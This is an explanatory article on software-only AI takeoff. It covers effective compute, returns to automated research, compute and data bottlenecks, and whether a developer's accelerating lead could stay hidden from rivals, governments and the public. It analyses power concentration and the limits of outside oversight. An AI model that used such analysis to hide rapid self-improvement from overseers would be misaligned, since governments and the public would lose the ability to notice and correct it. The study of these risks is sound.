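# Software-only AI takeoff and whether a lead could stay hidden

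## What a hidden lead in AI would be

A hidden lead in artificial intelligence is an advantage that one developer has over others when those others, or the governments concerned, do not know how large it is or that it exists. Developers can gain ground by buying more chips and building the data centers to run them, or by improving algorithms, data and training methods to get more out of the chips they have. Researchers call the second kind of gain software progress.

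Suppose two companies each run a gigawatt of AI chips, which use about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. One builds a second site of the same size. The other changes its code and training data so that training a model of a given ability takes half as much computation. By the usual measure, both companies have made the same gain. But outsiders could watch the first company build its site, which took land, permits, transformers and construction crews. The second company used some researchers and time on its existing machines, so its buildings look the same as before.

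Few people would worry about a single saving of this kind, but if AI systems come to do the research themselves, they could produce a long run of savings, each helping to produce the next. This is called a software-only takeoff, which means rapid, accelerating progress driven by automated research on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Several authors call it a software intelligence explosion. Whether a lead gained this way could grow large before rivals or governments noticed depends partly on how AI companies use their chips.

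### Chips, code and effective compute

An AI company uses computing power, or "compute", for training, inference and research experiments. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running a finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff. Research experiments are trial runs, mostly small, that staff use to find out which ideas are worth including in the next big training run.

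The experiments and other preparatory work cost far more than most accounts of AI suggest. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with 9.6 percent going to the final runs for released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they found shares of 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and the split in actual computation may be less lopsided because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. The Chinese figures were available only because both companies had disclosed their spending in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders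 seldom see how much they spend on the work that yields new methods.

Outsiders can estimate the hardware. They usually count it in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Actual performance can differ from these specifications. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts and divided roughly evenly between research and inference. At the same ratio of computing capacity to power, the gigawatt site in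 the example would hold around 900,000 H100-equivalents.

The H100-equivalent leaves software out by construction. Two companies with a million each count as equals even if one of them needs a tenth of the computation to reach the same result. Effective compute is the quantity that puts software back in. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute,

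where the efficiency gain is the factor by which better software has cut the computation needed for a given level of ability. Doubling either term doubles the product, which is the sense in which the two companies in the example have drawn level. For a real case, the article compares GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, with the later gpt-oss-20b. The two took the same amount of training compute, yet the newer one does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

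How fast the efficiency gain grows is very uncertain. The article's author guesses that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent credible interval from 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, efficiency doubles about every three and a half months; across the interval, the doubling time ranges from about two months to a year. If the guess is roughly right, a company could match the gigawatt site through code in about a third of a year. The equation is also a simplification, because some innovations save proportionally more compute as training runs get bigger. In one set of experiments the article discusses, the advantage of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) over an older design grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as training compute rose thirtyfold.

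The number is uncertain because analysts often do not know how much compute went into a model, so they cannot say how much of its ability came from software. The author also writes that one of his earlier papers implicitly assumed that every lab had equally good software at any given moment, which he now calls clearly false. A hidden software lead would be exactly the kind of difference between labs that this assumption rules out. Estimates of this type may therefore describe the industry tolerably well without showing that one company is ahead.

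### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the refinements that developers add after the main training run, and the resulting models make further improvements. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the design and research work of chip-industry firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them. The extra chips support better AI, which leads to better robots.

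Every loop has a delay between making an improvement and getting more capable AI from it. For software, the delay is mainly the time it takes to train a new leading model, which Forethought estimates at about three months, though fine-tuning and other refinements take much less. Factories need many months to adopt new chip technology and print a stock of new chips, and building new factories takes years. All these delays might shrink once AI is doing the work.

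Forethought expects companies to automate software research before chip research and chip production, mainly because software research is entirely virtual. AI companies also have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need to train a replacement for their researchers. Chip research is harder to automate because much of its knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, its tasks vary more, and its experiments have to be done physically. Chip production needs advanced robotics, where progress has been relatively slow. Software research also produces results sooner, which gives a company in a hurry another reason to focus on it.

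The software loop is easier to hide because it needs no construction and few outside parties. It can run on chips that are already installed, cooled and connected to the grid. Forethought's analysis of who would control each type of explosion was about the distribution of power, but it can also be used to work out who would be in a position to notice. Owners of existing chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States, would control a software explosion, and if it went far enough power could end up with a single company. Adding the chip technology loop would bring in the semiconductor supply chain, with firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion that needed all three loops would also involve mining, construction and energy, and China and the Gulf states would be more likely to play a large part. Nobody could keep that last kind secret for long, because it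 would amount to an industrial boom.

The software route might not work. Forethought estimates about a 50 percent chance that the software loop alone would produce accelerating progress, before accounting for human obstacles such as regulation. It also finds it fairly plausible that rapid software progress would stall after a thousandfold gain in effective compute, and that further progress would then depend on getting more chips. A leader would then have to hide its advantage while placing very large orders for hardware.

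Real companies add compute and improve their software at the same time. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A software lead would therefore probably develop during a visible expansion of data centres, and observers might attribute gains from better software to the extra compute.

### Time leads and capability gaps

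People who call one company "six months ahead" are describing a time lead, the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. A capability gap is the difference in level between the two at one moment. While everyone improves at a steady pace, either measure can stand in for the other. If the pace changes, the same time lead can correspond to a larger or smaller capability gap.

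Effective compute can serve as a rough stand-in for capability. If it grows tenfold a year at both companies, a six-month lead is a gap of about 3.2 times. If both speed up to a hundredfold a year, the same six months is a gap of 10 times. The gap also reaches 10 times if the two start level and only the leader speeds up for a year. The follower would then need another year at its old pace to reach the level the leader had at that point, but only six months if it had learned the leader's methods in the meantime. The lead in time therefore depends on what the follower does next, which can't be determined from the leader's current position.

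At the extreme, a lead of ten days could be a very large gap in ability, and an outside observer whose information was two weeks old would miss all of it. Forethought considers a theoretical ceiling at which effective compute doubles every day, and stresses that this is a limit and not a forecast. At that rate, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in ten days, which took about three years at the pace of the early 2020s. If the past relation between effective compute and ability held, the jump in ability would be about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

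### What can stay hidden, and from whom

Secrecy about an AI project can cover its existence, how capable its AI is, or how fast that AI is improving. The parties who might want to know these things have different ways of finding out.

| | The public | Rival companies | The developer's own government | Foreign states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | News, permits, company filings | Hiring, shared suppliers | Regulators, contracts, the company itself | Satellite images, open sources, spies |
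| How capable its AI is | Released models and their test scores | Close study of released models, industry talk | Tests before release, reports from the company | Released models, espionage |
| How fast it is improving | Dates and scores of successive releases, company statements | Comparison with their own progress, staff who change jobs | Internal measurements, if the company shares them | Espionage, guesses from releases |

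The rows get harder to establish from top to bottom. One photograph may be enough to show that a data center exists. Judging a model's capability requires access to it, and outsiders cannot test an internal model, which a company uses itself and has not released. Measuring the rate of improvement requires at least two dated measurements of capability, and showing that the rate is rising requires at least three. The columns are connected, because a company that publishes a fact for the benefit of its own country's citizens also reveals it to competitors and foreign intelligence services.

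Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, shows how much the rows can differ for a single developer. It is one of the best-known AI developers, and Epoch AI could estimate from outside that it had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 0.8 to 1.7 million. The public had less precise information about its rate of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it acknowledged that the true figure might exceed 2.

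METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, read the private version. At Anthropic's invitation, METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), with access to employees, data on training and compute, and results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, so anyone watching only the company's hardware would have had no reason to suspect it.

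In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), the commentator thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued for a one-off jump in the spring of 2026 and an otherwise unchanged trend. That argument fails once the internal models are included. METR had seen three recent ones, which finished training between July and October.

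The public now has the number but very little of the evidence behind it. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a fair point, and it shows how keeping information from rivals also keeps it from the public.

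A company can have every internal figure and still not know how quickly it is progressing, so some of what looks like secrecy is ignorance. METR's staff widened their own range for the speedup to between 1.3 and 3 times to allow for weaknesses in the benchmarks, and METR reports that its researchers and Anthropic's are both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. The assessment covered only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind sped up by as much over the same year, or whether the faster pace gave Anthropic a lead.

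## How automated research could raise capability on existing chips

Whether a speedup like Anthropic's fades or compounds depends on how much each improvement in AI helps in finding the next one. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes an early prediction of compounding by the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". According to CSET, some observers see the early stages of such an explosion in the way researchers now use AI, while others see ordinary tools in a process that people still run.

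By Anthropic's own figures, AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). AI completed 26 percent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. People still have to step in often. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced staff can finish in hours or days.

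### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company wants its next model to write code as well as the present one using half the computation. An AI agent reads the results of earlier experiments, proposes a change, such as a stricter filter on the training data, and writes the code for it. The agent can propose more changes than the company has chips to test, so it matters which ones the company tries. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which ideas would work.

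The agent then tries the change on small models. These tests can be informative because a model's performance often follows a regular curve as training compute rises. For example, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute (Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). But small tests can also mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Larger tests take chips that the company may not have to spare.

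How soon a successful change helps with the next round depends on how much training it needs. Some changes need none. Quantization, which stores a model's internal numbers with fewer digits, makes a finished model run faster. Better prompts and better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or call on other models) also work on an existing model. A company could start using changes like these within days. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for particular tasks, takes somewhat longer. A new architecture, or the stricter data filter in the example, has its full effect only after a new training run from scratch, which takes about three months.

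A company could therefore repeat the quick part of the loop many times during one big training run. These quick gains can also be large. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements made after the main training run were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally about a hundredfold, though only in particular domains.

The improved model then takes over the research. It may do better work, and if it also needs less compute to run, the company can run more copies on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

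Eth and Davidson note that the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, which is one reason the first months after full automation could look unremarkable. The copies would get more done as software improvements reduced the computation each task needed.

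### The growth equation

More researchers speed up progress, but good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Eth and Davidson illustrate these opposing effects with a toy model in which AI systems write research papers. One system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four systems need four and a half months. In this example, progress slows down even though the number of systems keeps growing.

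Now suppose the second doubling takes three papers instead of six. The pair finishes it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit within eight months. Some limit would stop this before then, but the example shows how much the pace of progress depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

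Economists who study research use an equation for the same contest, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a version of it to AI. Write S for the level of software and E for the research input, and choose units that make the constant equal to one:

growth rate of S = E^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well extra effort turns into extra speed. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder the next improvement becomes as software gets better.

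For software to improve at a steady rate, E^λ has to rise exactly as fast as S^β. Each doubling of S then takes β/λ doublings of research input. Turned the other way round, each doubling of research input yields λ/β doublings of S. This ratio is the returns to software research:

r = λ/β

So far the researchers could be people. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour, and E rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of E gives

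growth rate of S = S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

When λ > β (equivalently, r > 1), the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. When r = 1, the growth rate stays constant. When r < 1, it falls, though software keeps improving.

Under the equation, each doubling of S multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ = 1, β equals 1/r, and this time ratio becomes 2^(1/r − 1). At r = 1.2 the ratio is 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before. At r = 0.8 it is 1.19, so each takes about 19 percent more.

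If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, would take a little over six months at r = 1.2, ten months at r = 1 and about two years at r = 0.8. Duplicated work reduces both the speed-up when r is above 1 and the slowdown when r is below 1. If λ were 0.5 and r still 1.2, each doubling would take only about 6 percent less time than the one before.

A company below the threshold of r = 1 could still move quickly for a while. Eth and Davidson consider r = 0.7, again starting from a doubling time of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so all five together give a roughly thirtyfold gain in a bit under a year. They think this is perhaps similar to the yearly progress of leading AI systems at the time of writing, including hardware growth. A rival or government worried about a hidden lead would therefore still have reason to worry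 if r were below 1.

### How fast software improves now

Before AI has taken over the work, researchers can estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of software by that of research effort. Both rates are hard to measure, especially the growth rate of software.

Epoch AI's tenfold-a-year figure is one author's judgement based on studies whose estimates vary widely. Central estimates for the main phase of training (pre-training) run from 3 to 20 times a year, and the widest range runs from 2 to 400. Some studies pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it at different dates and measure how fast the training compute fell. Estimates made this way can be badly wrong when they rely on only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold improvement were repeated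 every month, software progress over a year would be 5^12, or more than 200 million times.

Other studies fit a statistical model of compute, time and ability to a larger set of AI models. This approach requires stronger assumptions, including that every lab has equally good software at a given moment. Parker Whitfill, an economist who works on these estimates, argued that this assumption could bias the results in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the rate one paper found.

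None of the studies fully measures progress in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training, because companies publish too little about how much compute they use for it. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of threefold a year for this progress but did not explain it. A study listed by Epoch AI found that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests.

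Most of these figures concern training, but the compute needed to run a model matters more for the size of an automated workforce. Tadepalli therefore starts from the fall in inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Adjusted for better hardware, the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download, imply an efficiency gain of about 3.2 times a year. Because the data cover few models over a short period, Tadepalli pools this result with three estimates from training and gets about 2.5 times a year. Eth and Davidson had assumed that efficiency doubles every six months for both training and running models, or a factor of four a year.

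These numbers differ partly in what they count, so they are not rival measurements of one thing. They share a weakness that bears on secrecy. If a leading company found a much cheaper way to run its internal models and kept it secret, estimates based on the prices of open models would not reflect it.

### What the data give for r

Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to Epoch AI's existing estimate for image recognition. The efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch estimated r at 1.4, using the number of researchers in the field to measure effort. Similar work gave 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems and 1.1 for linear programming, but these fields are further from today's leading AI systems.

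Later work has not narrowed the range much. Davidson and Houlden (2025), who also used computer vision, give a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli lists their result alongside others, including results from Ho and Whitfill (2025) for two fields and Erdil and colleagues (2024) for computer chess.

| Field | Central r | Range | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI, cited by Eth and Davidson |
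| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most central values are above 1, but only the one for language models has a range entirely above 1. Eth and Davidson adjust their raw figures for factors those figures leave out. They raise them by up to a factor of two because post-training and running models faster multiply the gains from better training, and plausibly by another factor of two because new abilities count for more than efficiency alone. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which they then cut to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made all the historical progress with a growing supply of chips, and the supply would not grow in a software-only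 takeoff. These corrections are educated guesses, and each is big enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

The simple equation also assumes that AI can do the whole job. Tadepalli drops that assumption and separates two kinds of progress: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work a chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks quickly and then has to wait for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same number of AI workers over more tasks. Progress speeds up for good only if the returns on both are above 1.

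Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software. If research work divides between short and long tasks as Tadepalli assumes, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. The estimated returns on capability are 3.45, well above 1, compared with 1.07 for efficiency in the table. In this calculation, human bottlenecks are therefore less of an obstacle than the cost of running the AI, but the range for capability, 0.60 to 8.22, doesn't rule them out.

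When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, against 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. AI companies have internal records that could help establish the actual rate. Outsiders mostly have open models and price lists, so a company could learn that it was past the threshold well before anyone else had reason to suspect it.

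### How far the gains could run

Whatever r is today, it must fall to zero at the physical limit of what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think that limit is only slightly above the capability of the first AI that can do all AI research. Humans were the first animals on Earth able to do science and are probably not the best possible scientists. Training such an AI will also probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that AI could learn more efficiently.

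In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the distance to the limit. They interviewed people about how AI could become more efficient than the brain and how large the gains might be, then had reviewers check the answers. When readers objected that the resulting range was too narrow, one of the authors replied that it was "totally fair" to want a much wider one. The estimate is thus closer to a survey of informed guesses than to a measurement. The distance matters a good deal for the size of a lead. In the worked example with r = 1.2, a ceiling at a thousandfold gain would end the acceleration after about six months.

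### Better data and changes that need scale

Another reason to doubt the estimates of r is uncertainty about what past software progress consisted of. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, it should have risen about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with the two models' algorithms, which don't look very different.

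Better data could account for a large part of the gap. Developers used to train on barely sorted text from the web. Now they filter it heavily, add artificial text aimed at the skills they want, and pay large sums for expert-made material. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it copied for 3 percent of the training compute, but the full saving is smaller because the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the original.

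The other explanation is that some changes improve efficiency more as training runs get bigger. The main evidence is that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale. Extending the curves from the same experiments to about 10^23 operations, near the largest training runs of 2024 and 2025 by one measure, gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and from Chinchilla rebalancing, which corrected the balance between model size and amount of training data. Other innovations added little. If this explanation is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from two older ones that became more valuable as companies bought more chips.

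The evidence for this has a large gap, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the curves must be extrapolated across five more orders of magnitude. The curves also imply software progress of only 2.23 times a year at the top end, well short of tenfold. In the year before the article, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

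The two corrections change r in opposite directions. Many older estimates assumed that software improved about threefold a year. Replacing that with tenfold would roughly double r, because growth rates enter the calculation as logarithms. But if part of the improvement came from larger training runs, the older estimates attributed to research some gains that came from more computing, and r on a fixed stock of chips would be lower. The article's author now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out. He puts the chance of something as extreme as a hundred-thousandfold software gain in one year at about 15 percent.

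He also allows that AI could keep improving through better training data and practice tasks alone, in which case a company could carry on with the chips it has.

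## Whether experiments, training time and data would slow it down

A company that added no chips would soon have far more AI researchers than it could run experiments for. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this shortage of computing power the best objection to a software-only takeoff, although he doesn't think it succeeds. Researchers usually have to try an idea to find out whether it works. Planning experiments better can help for a while, but as ideas get harder to find, each new one takes more experiments. On a fixed stock of chips, progress would eventually slow down however many AI researchers the company had.

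### The ceiling on speed

Economists describe this trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let K be research compute, L cognitive labour (the thinking, whether people or AI systems do it) and F the research input that the two produce together:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity σ (sigma) describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits what any amount of labour can achieve.

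Take σ = 0.5 and equal weights. Then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

F = 2KL / (K + L)

Start with K and L both at 1, which makes F equal to 1, and hold K there. Ten times the labour raises F to 20/11, or about 1.8. A hundred times the labour raises it to 1.98. F never reaches 2, so unlimited AI labour can at most double research input. Other elasticities give very different results from the same starting point:

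| Elasticity σ | F with 10 times the labour | F with 1,000 times | F with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

Even the first row allows for a lead. In the earlier example, a tenfold gap opened when growth rose from tenfold to hundredfold a year, and that rise takes only a doubling of pace.

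The second row is close to an estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing, which researchers at Epoch AI used to argue that a software-only takeoff would stall early. Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide because the economic studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas a takeoff would multiply labour many thousands of times. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

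He also finds the low ceilings implausible. A ceiling of 2 means that trillions of perfect researchers, arriving today, could only double the pace of software progress, even though they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the code. He prefers a σ between 0.83 and 1, and in that range he expects compute to matter little until late in a takeoff. That seems a little generous given the table, where the two ends of his range already differ by a factor of three at a thousand times the labour. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow a hundred-thousandfold in under a year without more hardware.

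Fixed compute makes acceleration harder even at σ = 1, where there is no ceiling. As software improves, only the labour input to research grows, so if labour and compute have equal weights, r has to be above 2 rather than 1 for progress to accelerate. Eth and Davidson in effect allowed for this when they halved their estimate of r.

### What AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. Suppose that compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If compute can replace researchers, a company that minimises its costs will buy so much more of it that compute takes a larger share of the budget. If it can't, the company needs more researchers to go with the extra compute, and their share rises. Writing w for the wage and p for the price of compute, the relationship is

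ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/p)

so the slope of a fitted line is an estimate of σ. The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

When K is research compute, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which would mean researchers and compute can easily substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and measured the number of such experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. Elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make extra labour useless without extra experiments.

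The two versions give different results because the price of computation and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace people. But training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper, so a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Measured by the price of an experiment, companies were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they had no good substitute for it.

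The data on this point are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent one dollar on it in 2024 for every three on training, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Using a fixed ratio assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant. The ratio also fits badly with Epoch AI's later estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, though the two may define training differently. One result does favour the second version. Adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate of σ enormously, which should not have happened if the first version were correct.

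*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a broader paper that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes these findings as inconclusive. That seems right, since they rest on 27 observations and one borrowed ratio.

### Cheaper experiments

Davidson's main reply to the objection is that research needs experiments, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, all on the same chips. Doubling both inputs doubles F at any elasticity, even 0.5, so the condition for acceleration goes back to r > 1.

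This works only if small or older models remain good enough to test on. If every experiment has to use, say, one percent of the compute in the largest training run, better software doesn't help, because it makes the largest run more capable by the same factor. Davidson answers that companies may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. He also points out that over the past ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

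That is good evidence against a strict version of the bottleneck. It is weaker if much of the progress came from methods that pay off only at large scale, as the Transformer did. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how this could work:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. While A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability. Once A has caught up, further improvements don't raise capability until the company gets more compute, so AI researchers could produce a leap in algorithms that has no visible effect. The paper also suggests a more hopeful explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute each year, and researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for different methods.

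A company that lacked compute for experiments could also use the chips that serve its customers. OpenAI splits its compute roughly evenly between research and inference, so it could nearly double its research compute without building another data center, although customers would notice the loss of service.

### Training time and uneven automation

Training runs also take time, and on fixed chips a company has to choose between long runs and frequent ones. Suppose software efficiency has risen fourfold since the last big run, which took three months. Another three-month run would give a fourfold gain in effective compute, and a six-week run would give a twofold gain. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, where software improved a thousandfold in a little over six months, there would be time for only two three-month runs. Part of the gain would then exist as methods not yet used in a full run,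 and the company would know their value only from small trials. Prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning avoid most of this wait, so training time would delay a takeoff more than it would prevent one.

AI may also speed up some parts of the work much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes that are both necessary and whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two start out equal and AI improves only the second, overall efficiency A can at most double, by the same arithmetic as in the case with σ = 0.5. Some improvements also have low limits. Code that already gets half of a chip's theoretical performance can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with new architectures. Progress could therefore speed up briefly and then stall.

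Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others.

### Practice in the outside world

A company could have all the compute it wanted and still lack the data to make its AI good at anything besides AI research. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that this lack of data would stop a closed data center from producing general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

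Reed observes that AI systems get good at what they can practise. The web contains a huge amount of actual code, but for most other jobs it contains descriptions and advice. He compares training on descriptions and advice to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. A system that learned more from each example would still be stuck on jobs that had no examples.

He thinks simulated practice wouldn't solve the problem because researchers inside the data center couldn't tell whether the simulation was right. Even in programming, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test of coding ability. Some information also doesn't exist until someone goes out and creates it, such as what customers will choose when given the chance.

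Davidson disagrees in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the news site Transformer. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, so it must be possible to learn far more efficiently than current AI does. He thinks automated researchers could develop a more efficient learning method mostly on digital tasks. If one system quickly learned law, Pokémon and drug discovery, it would probably have a general way of learning, and a small sample of real-world tasks might be enough to confirm this. Reed doubts that anyone could choose between two such methods without testing them on a varied set of real problems.

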